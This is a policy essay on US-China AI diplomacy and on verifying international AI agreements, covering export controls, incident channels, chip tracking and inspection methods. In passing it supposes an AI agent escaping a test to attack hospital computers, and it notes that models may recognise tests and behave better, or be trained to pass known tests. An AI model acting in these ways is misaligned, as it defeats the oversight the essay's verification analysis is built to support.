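Putnam's theory explains whether a government can get a deal accepted, but explains less about where the idea for the deal comes from or how long the deal survives. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, studied a network of scientists and disarmament campaigners who worked across the Cold War divide. In the 1980s they had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, such people could promote their ideas more freely but were less effective at getting the state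 to carry them out.

It is hard to introduce outside ideas to a centralised state because few people can let them in, but once those people adopt an idea, the rest of the state follows. In an open state, many officials and legislators will listen to an idea, but just as many can later obstruct or reverse its adoption. Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, halted Soviet nuclear tests for about eighteen months from August 1985, although the United States kept testing. An American president who wanted to do the same would have had to contend with Congress and the weapons laboratories.

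Other scholars doubt that the ideas mattered so much. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that researchers had built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few simple accounts of the economic pressure on Moscow. They are probably right that this imbalance exaggerates the campaigners' influence. But the paradox still partly holds, because it also concerns what happens after a leader makes a decision, whatever the reason for it.

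American AI policy fits the pattern well. Concern about extreme risks spread quickly from researchers to the White House, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A former Biden official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that Beijing's initial response to the idea of talking about AI safety was "essentially a cold shoulder". Beijing changed its approach after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that it would give up little by talking.

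China is much less certain to carry out what it has since adopted. The Soviet state owned its weapons laboratories, while founders control most of the leading Chinese start-ups. China's rules also still require little of its labs on extreme risks, so the labs have few such duties to obey or ignore.

### What Washington can do to a lab

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Formally, a lab could refuse to show the government its model and release it anyway.

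The US government can restrict a lab's models without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw the models, its most advanced, until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

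This is strong evidence that Washington can stop a release within a day, but weaker evidence that it could keep a promise to do so. An export order is meant to deny technology to foreigners, and officials can lift it as quickly as they impose it. In early November, the administration was also refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information. A Chinese negotiator who accepted an American promise of testing before release would not know which tests the labs had agreed to, or what would happen to a model that failed.

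The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that American courts help decide how far the government can pressure a lab. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

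A lab that objected to an international agreement could also go to court, and might win in one court and lose in another. The dispute also shows that the government can use its power to discourage caution, since Washington punished a lab for insisting on limits.

### What Beijing can do to a lab

China's government has a formal veto over public releases of generative AI, which the United States government lacks. A company must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public, and the regulator can withhold approval. But the registration rules do not cover a model that a lab uses only internally or offers only to customers abroad. The registration assessment also mostly checks for forbidden content, so Beijing would have to change what it covers before it could support an agreement on dangerous abilities.

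In 2026 the Chinese government started to build a second set of controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the state planning agency was involved in the commerce ministry's talks with labs about foreign access to their models. RANE reported that officials also considered restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to leak proprietary model technology.

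The ministry published its proposal on 16 October. It covers 23 AI technologies, including some involved in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the limits would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The controls would not cover technology that a company has already published, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Concordia AI called the plan "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its October briefing.

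Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, although public consultation on the full proposal ran until 15 November. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing their models openly and licensing them abroad. Two companies are a small sample, and the account had reason to make the process look smooth. Still, Beijing got two leading labs to comply with a new duty in less than a week. An American lab might have challenged such a rule in court.

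The Chinese state can also influence labs informally, including through its shareholdings and its control over researchers' travel. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese firms follow government priorities because they depend on the state for resources, and tighter American export controls increase this dependence. If so, the controls make Chinese labs easier for Beijing to direct, which would help an agreement only if Beijing wanted to restrain them.

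Both governments used export law when a model alarmed them in 2026. Export law helps a government keep technology from its rival, but it is an awkward basis for cooperating with that rival. The Commerce Department's order would have been an obstacle for an American official who wanted Chinese testers to examine Mythos 5 in June, and a Chinese lab sharing a restricted model for the same purpose would now have to consult China's commerce ministry.

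### Expertise in one office, authority in another

The American officials who understand frontier models best lack the power to stop them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, can judge whether a model would help a hacker, but it mainly examines American models by agreement with the labs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of the Commerce Department, can block an export, but it is a licensing office, not a testing body. The Treasury, which neither tests models nor licenses exports, leads the dialogue with China.

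China has a similar gap. The Cyberspace Administration has authority over AI services offered to the public and relies on a technical committee, TC260, to write its AI safety framework. Geopolitechs describes the committee as technically powerful and the government as more cautious than the academics who debate AI policy. Many of those academics seem to have little influence on policy. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models in depth but apparently cannot require labs to hand over unreleased ones, and the foreign and commerce ministries hold the talks with the United States.

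The gap would matter most in an emergency. Suppose a Chinese lab's agent escapes from a test and starts attacking hospital computers in Ohio. An engineer notices and tells a manager, who calls the company's lawyers. China's rules give most companies four hours to report a serious cyber incident to the provincial cyberspace office. That office has to decide whether the event qualifies and tell Beijing, where an official needs approval to inform Washington. The message may then go to a Treasury official, who has to find a colleague who can understand it.

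An American lab would report incidents by a different route that has the same weakness. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The reports go to the state's emergency office instead of a federal one. Neither set of rules was written with a foreign government in mind. Each could be adapted in a few months, which would make the incident channel far more useful than another statement of principle.

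### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with senior officials who worked on AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the agencies that usually handle AI took supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

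Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, attributes the lack of progress partly to a mismatch between the two delegations' aims. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

The Geneva talks still seem to have helped produce a result. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Concordia AI treats as a product of the talks. It was a statement of principle with no means of verification, but both leaders had endorsed it.

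The talks then lapsed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). For more than a year, the two governments argued about chips instead.

In the spring of 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) calls this the end of a two-year freeze. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less committed, telling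 Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during an eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This made officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for the AI talks. Unlike the diplomats in Geneva, they have the authority to make bargains, but they may also be tempted to trade safety commitments for chips or soybeans.

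Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would be in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", though the Chinese announcement did not use it.

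*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, described what Chinese negotiators hoped to discuss in November. The two sides would try to define a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would follow if one side failed to. The US government was less specific about penalties. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

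The Chinese account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could build trust with China first because the federal government would probably be slow. California has laws that bind most American frontier labs. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and an agreement between a state and a foreign government may need Congress's consent, so it would be easier for California to set an example for China than to make it a promise.

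The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI. The Chinese summary did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced one result, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But by 28 November neither side had explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

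It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may have held a session there without announcing it. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on 24 November for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have published a date, a list of participants or an outcome by early December. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

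### Does rivalry explain all of this?

The history of the talks weakens the case that the origins of AI labs matter much. Those origins, such as Zhipu's in Tsinghua and Anthropic's in OpenAI, were the same in May 2026 as in May 2024, so they cannot explain why the talks stopped and then started again. Some details had changed, such as the amount of state money in Chinese start-ups, but nobody suggests that this led the governments to resume talks.

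Changes in leaders and in models explain the timing much better. The talks lapsed when a new president with little interest in them took office. The two governments agreed to restart them within weeks of the alarm over Mythos, although another four months passed before the first session. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* includes one contributor's view that Beijing feared American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms and infrastructure remained exposed to them. Beijing would have had the same fear if Mythos had come from a university or a government laboratory.

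Rivalry also limits what the talks can achieve. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into sessions for airing grievances or failed because of unrelated disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington among the threats to good relations.

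Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on export controls can change its calculations. If he is right, how Chinese labs are funded or staffed hardly matters until the pressure works. The Shenzhen understanding is some evidence against him, though a vague promise is easy to make in bad faith.

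The best reply is that rivalry determines when the governments talk, while the structure of each country's AI industry affects what they can deliver. Their most concrete common positions so far, reached in Lima and Shenzhen, concern armed forces that take orders from the state, so no company has to agree to them. Officials have found it harder to work out the details of promises that need a lab's cooperation. The governments have agreed on an incident channel, but two months after the announcement its staffing and procedures were not public, and the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen produced no mechanism for testing models.

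This pattern does not prove the point, because military principles are also easier to agree on for being short and impossible to check. A promise about companies would be difficult even between friendly countries with identical labs. But involving companies adds people who can refuse, as Putnam's theory would predict.

Domestic structure also affected who came to the talks and what they could offer. In Geneva, China's foreign ministry could not bind the country's AI regulators. In Washington, Bessent's Treasury was preparing a dialogue while the Commerce Department prepared new chip restrictions. Bessent later had to play down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Fudan University notes that a House committee also advanced tighter chip controls around the time of the May summit. Chinese negotiators who want chips in return for safety commitments must therefore consider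 whether the president could deliver them.

### Two navies in 1972

Governments with very different political systems have kept a practical agreement before. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews sometimes pointed guns at each other or cut across each other's course. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Any accident could have started a fight that neither government wanted.

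The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Ships shadowing a foreign vessel had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, and each navy had to warn of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans did not, so the agreement left the distance to captains' judgement.

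Each year officers from both navies met to review incidents. They kept the meetings professional and largely out of the news, and the agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. In a 1985 article in *International Security*, Sean Lynn-Jones called it "a quiet success for arms control" and reported that serious incidents had become less frequent. The agreement did not depend on trust between the two political systems, because both navies feared the same accidents and each could see at once if the other broke the rules.

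The agreement also needed approval from very few people. The president made it as an executive agreement, so the Senate did not have to vote, and the people who signed it commanded the ships. One navy served a democracy and the other a one-party state, but they were similar organisations, and a captain who ignored the rules could lose his command in either.

An AI incident channel could begin as an executive agreement with a short list of incidents that both sides fear, such as an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking foreign computers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views Concordia AI summarised in May, recommends narrow cooperation of this kind and considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. But Bessent does not command OpenAI the way Gorshkov commanded a destroyer, and the Chinese commerce ministry does not command DeepSeek that way either.

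The two countries' own record is less encouraging. They signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998 that provided for regular meetings between their armed forces, but China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way, most likely during a crisis.

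The annual meetings of the 1970s suggest a partial remedy, because they gave officers who already knew one another a routine reason to talk, even when their governments were on bad terms. The equivalent for AI would be a named official in each country who understands the models, can order a lab to report an incident, and meets the same foreign colleague every year, but neither government has publicly appointed one.

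## Which differences between the two systems make compliance easier or harder to check?

If the United States and China agreed on rules for their AI labs, each would want a way to verify that the other was complying. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement needed no inspectors, because each captain could see whether the other ship had come too close. But nobody outside an AI lab can see what it is training, or whether it stopped when a test went badly. How well verification would work depends partly on the labs' origins, but more on where they keep their chips.

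### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a method that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Companies would declare their large groups of AI chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The lab really did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
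- Nobody used the declared chips for other large projects.
- No large groups of chips went undeclared.

"Large" here means thousands of advanced chips running for months, which covers the training of frontier models and leaves most smaller users alone.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of the four methods inspectors were worst at detecting. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 10 percent of hidden data centres, the government would build a hidden data centre and have about a 10 percent chance of being caught.

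The method tracks chips because they are bulky, expensive and made for AI. Algorithms fit on a disk and electricity has many other uses, so both are harder to track. But chips improve every year and better algorithms need fewer of them, so a permitted group of chips will eventually do what only a forbidden one can do now, and verification could not suppress a given ability for ever. Baker and colleagues therefore expect it to cover the newest abilities while other people prepare defences against them.

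*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates how well governments could check compliance with different agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that a lab could train one model across many small data centres.

| Agreement | Could governments check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
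| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The Shenzhen understanding, that a human should be involved in any major military operation, belongs in the last row. An outsider cannot tell from a missile's flight whether an officer or a program chose the target. A promise to warn of incidents is easier to check, since a government that receives a warning can look for the attack in its own networks, but it cannot know when the other side has failed to send one.

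### Six sources of evidence

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 survey, sorts methods by how much the inspected country has to permit. Baker and colleagues describe six methods. They call them layers because each could in principle answer all four questions, so one could make up for the failure of another.

| Source of evidence | What the lab has to allow | What is not ready |
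|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips that record and sign what they compute | Features that a determined state could not break |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Installation in its data centres, and a way to read encrypted traffic | The strongest versions, which need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns of sampled work | Sensors, and access to models, code and data for the reruns | Tests that expose faked records, and computers both sides trust |
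| Whistleblower programmes | Regular private contact between staff and inspectors | Little, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews with staff | Questions within an agreed scope | Little, but staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Little, but other countries may not believe the findings |

The most revealing evidence would come from the AI chips. Some already offer confidential computing, which lets an outsider run an agreed test on a secret model without seeing the model or showing the lab the test questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined did this with code that all of them could inspect and data that each kept private.

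Harack thinks the security of existing AI chips is good enough for commercial models but warns that their makers did not design them to resist the United States or China. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. If existing AI chips prove too weak, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each country would also have to trust chips from the other's suppliers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and inspectors cannot examine the whole of an advanced chip without destroying it.

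Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. While a lab trains a model, its equipment would produce short codes, each matching one exact set of data without revealing it. Later the lab would bring the data to the neutral centre, where computers would confirm that it matched the codes, run the tests and release only the results. The tests could stay secret too, which matters because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to pass, and because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

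Estimates of how long it would take to prepare monitoring devices vary a lot. Harack and colleagues think separate devices could take as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues expect that precise monitoring might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) allows one to two years to develop one such device and another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips. The longer estimate is more believable, especially when each side has to make sure that the other has not hidden a spying function in the device.

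Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler approach that governments could start now. Countries would register their AI chips, inspectors would count a random sample in each data centre, and cameras would watch for chips leaving. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. A stolen chip is hard to find because it looks much like other computer parts and, unlike uranium, emits nothing distinctive. The main gap is that nobody has centrally tracked the millions of chips already in use.

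*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how strict such a system might become. It is a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The researchers accept that the political will for this does not exist. The treaty's limits would also cover many university departments, so a rule that is easy to check can reach far beyond the frontier labs.

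### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that checks under an arms agreement must reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a large military advantage. When an inspection that could detect cheating would also give the other side that advantage, there may be no level of openness that both sides can accept, even if both are honest.

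In their model one state may arm in secret and another watches it. An agreement without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects the effort if the effort fails. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race, and k is the cost of trying. G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and δ is the weight both states put on the future. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

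Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1, G is 60 and δ is close to 1. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If spies alone would detect a failed effort 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 10 = 2.8, so the state cheats. Inspections that raise detection to 60 percent raise the expected loss to 6.4, so the state complies. This assumes the inspectors learn nothing else of value. If they also learn how to cripple the state's defences, it will refuse to admit them.

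Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons programme left to hide, because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory.

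The trade-off for AI is mildest when inspectors only count chips. Baker and colleagues point out that a list of data centres is much less useful to a competitor than a model or its training code, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. American labs would probably worry most about inspectors who could learn their training methods, because their models are the most advanced.

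Chinese labs have a reason to hide even a list of their data centres. Graylin and colleagues report that the labs' frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they reach through partners abroad. An honest declaration would name the data centres that Washington is trying to stop them from using. A Chinese lab might therefore refuse to declare its sites even if it had broken no safety rules, and Americans would reasonably suspect a violation, as they did with Iraq. The United States could promise not to use declarations to enforce its chip controls, but a later administration or Congress might break that promise.

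### What the chemical industry accepted

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem with private companies, because some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into products such as ink and pesticides. Its negotiators involved the industry early. In the late 1980s several countries rehearsed inspections at working plants, and in 1989 governments and chemical companies met in Canberra to discuss the treaty. Companies wanted to protect their trade secrets, but they also wanted the public to stop associating them with poison gas. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so American firms expected to lose sales if the United States did not join.

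The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules limit what inspectors learn. Companies declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and international inspectors visit some of them. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. During a challenge inspection, the inspected side may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. A neutral data centre that reported only whether a model had passed its tests would similarly limit what inspectors learn.

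The Chemical Weapons Convention has been better at checking companies than at catching governments that cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and kept some of its chemical weapons programme secret. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from several security agreements, lists how to respond to a confirmed violation among the problems that still need work.

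AI labs have less reason to help than chemical companies had. No treaty threatens their exports, and secrecy about training methods is worth far more to them than secrecy about pesticide plants was to chemical companies. But the labs know better than diplomats which records would reveal a forbidden training run, and their conditional support for a verifiable pause gives governments a reason to ask for their help.

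### Two sites out of ten

Suppose a country declares ten data centres, one of which secretly hosts a forbidden training run, and inspectors visit two at random in each of five rounds. The probability of missing that site is 0.8 in each round, so the chance of visiting it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If the country has 50 sites and inspectors still visit two per round, the chance falls to 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent.

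| Sites | Visits per round | Other conditions | Chance of success in five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | None | 67% |
| 50 | 2 | None | 18% |
| 50 | 10 | None | 67% |
| 50 | 2 | Training run spread over five sites | 66% |
| 10 | 2 | Inspectors recognise the violation only half the time | 41% |
| 10 | 2 | Guilty site is not on the list | 0% |

In this calculation, fifty data centres owned by three companies are as hard for inspectors to cover as fifty owned by thirty, so the number of sites matters more than who owns them. Spreading a training run over five of the 50 sites makes it much more likely that inspectors will reach at least one site involved, but they would find less evidence at each.

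The example assumes that inspectors may enter any site on the list, that the lab cannot predict their choice and move the run, and that the inspectors can recognize a violation. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Baker and colleagues describe a large gap between finding a data centre and determining what its chips are doing, and the most reliable ways of closing that gap are not yet ready. The inspections in the example also fail if the list omits the site where the violation takes place, however many inspections are made.

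China has more frontier labs than the United States, but with about fifteen in total, the difference adds just a few declarations to check. The number of labs would matter more if small labs could train dangerous models, because inspectors would then need to cover many more sites.

### Owned, rented and offshore chips

Google, Meta and Alibaba run their own data centres, while Anthropic buys much of its computing capacity from cloud companies, including its shareholders Amazon and Google. Renting makes checking easier because two companies hold records of the same work. If Anthropic declared a small training run, an inspector could ask Amazon how many chips it had supplied and for how long. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations, so that a company that stayed silent would come under suspicion. This check is weaker when the cloud company owns part of the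 lab and earns money from its models, since it might prefer not to look for violations.

If a Chinese lab trains a model on computers rented in a third country, inspectors need that country's permission, which an agreement between Washington and Beijing does not provide. That country's government may be easier to persuade than China's, particularly if it depends on American chips. Offshore training by Chinese labs could therefore help American inspectors, but only if the labs disclosed where they were doing it.

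American chip controls make compliance easier to check in some ways and harder in others. Scher and Thiergart argue that keeping advanced chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need. But tighter controls on rented chips could push Chinese labs back to domestic data centres and Huawei hardware, which Americans would find harder to inspect and trust. Graylin and colleagues report that people who use Huawei's chips consider them about two generations behind the leading ones. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system. A training run on weaker chips should need more chips and more electricity, which might make it easier to spot by satellite.

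### Company structure and Biopreparat

A lab inside a platform company can hide a forbidden project among a great deal of ordinary work. Alibaba's data centres also serve other businesses, which would not want inspectors looking through their files. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones and when the technology runs through the whole economy, because checks then expose a lot that has nothing to do with weapons. AI in a large internet company meets both conditions. The difficulty is about the same at Google as at Alibaba or Tencent, so it does not favour either country.

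A lab can break a rule more quietly when one founder makes the decisions, as at DeepSeek. A stock-exchange listing adds a modest check. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among the weaker, supplementary ways to verify compliance. An auditor might notice that a lab had paid for far more computing than its declared projects needed, but this is less likely when the spending is part of a large parent company's total.

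State-backed labs pose a different problem, because the government that promises to admit inspectors also directs the people they will inspect. The worst precedent is the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat eventually employed roughly 30,000 people, and its institutes worked on turning diseases such as plague and smallpox into weapons.

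Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British experts visited several institutes in January 1991, but their hosts concealed evidence and denied that the work was military. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia then agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to one another's sites, including commercial ones. When Russian experts visited Pfizer's American plants, the drug industry worried about its secrets and reputation. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, partly to protect companies' confidential information.

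No public evidence suggests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing academy is a civilian front for weapons work, as Biopreparat was. But the Biopreparat case shows that inspectors cannot rely on an organisation's civilian status, which applies equally to American companies with defence contracts. It also shows why the list of computing sites should not depend on who runs them. A treaty that covered only the well-known companies would miss a new institute that nobody had heard of.

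### People who might talk

Evidence from people involved in AI development is attractive because gathering it needs no new technology and training a frontier model takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to a version of Google's Gemini. A violation would also involve data-centre staff, suppliers and accountants. Baker and colleagues concede that a government could limit knowledge of a violation to a small, carefully watched group, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers a lab needs.

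Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, is a reason for caution about these numbers. It employed far more people than any AI lab's model team, yet about 15 years passed before a senior insider reached the West. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and the penalty for talking was severe.

Staff movement produced several of the American labs, and it probably makes secrets harder to keep in the United States, because former employees can't be fired for revealing them. American companies have tried to silence people too, and Baker and colleagues cite reporting that leading AI firms suppressed whistleblowers. Chinese researchers also change employers, but one who reported a violation to foreign inspectors would take a greater risk than an American would, particularly under the new travel controls.

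Baker and colleagues propose regular face-to-face meetings between inspectors and staff, so that a government could not easily tell which employee had disclosed something. This would help in both countries, but Beijing would have to exempt the meetings from its travel and technology rules, and Washington would need a similar exemption for American engineers who discuss controlled technology with Chinese inspectors. Until then, the two governments could not expect equally good evidence from each other's lab staff, and American negotiators would have reason to demand more physical checks to compensate.

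### What open weights allow outsiders to check

Chinese labs release their strongest models as open weights more often than American labs do, which makes those models easier for foreign evaluators to test. Evaluators can run them on their own computers, repeat a test as often as they like, and study the models' internal activity without asking the developer. The lab cannot watch the tests or substitute a safer version. A government could use such tests to check, for example, a promise that published models would not help people make nerve agents.

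A model might still recognise a test and behave better than usual, and its behaviour does not reveal everything about how the lab trained it. By the time outsiders find a problem, it is too late to recall the model, and someone who removes its safeguards may be in a country that never joined the agreement.

Outsiders also learn nothing from open weights about models a lab has not released. Baker and colleagues give examples of conduct that tests of public products would miss, such as dangerous research inside the company or a private system running cyberattacks. A lab could publish a harmless model every month while training a forbidden one. Open weights are therefore good evidence of compliance with a rule about releases but poor evidence of compliance with a rule about development, such as a pause.

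Releasing a model's weights publicly makes it harder to enforce an agreement that relies on monitoring every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government could monitor every copy of a dangerous model by keeping its weights inside a secure data centre and watching that centre closely. Nobody can do this once thousands of people have downloaded the model. It remains possible for American labs that sell access through their own servers, although outsiders then depend on the lab for access to test the model.

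Chinese labs may not keep publishing their model weights. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed as a business choice. An agreement that relied on open weights could lose its best evidence of compliance whenever a company found it more profitable to stop publishing them.
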